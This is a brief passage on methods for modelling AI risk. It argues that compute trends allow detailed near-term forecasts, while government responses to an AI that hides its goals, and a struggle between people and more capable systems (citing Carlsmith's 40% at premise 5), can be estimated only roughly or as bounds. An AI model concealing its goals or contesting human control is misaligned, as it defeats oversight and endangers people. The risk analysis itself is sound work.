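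A modeller of AI risk would have to switch early from detailed forecasts to rougher methods. Trends in computing power might support detailed forecasts for a few years, but governments' responses to a system that hides its goals could be estimated only roughly at best. For a struggle between people and much more capable systems, which Carlsmith covers with a single probability of 40% at premise 5, there may be no agreed model structure to simplify, and the modeller could report only bounds.
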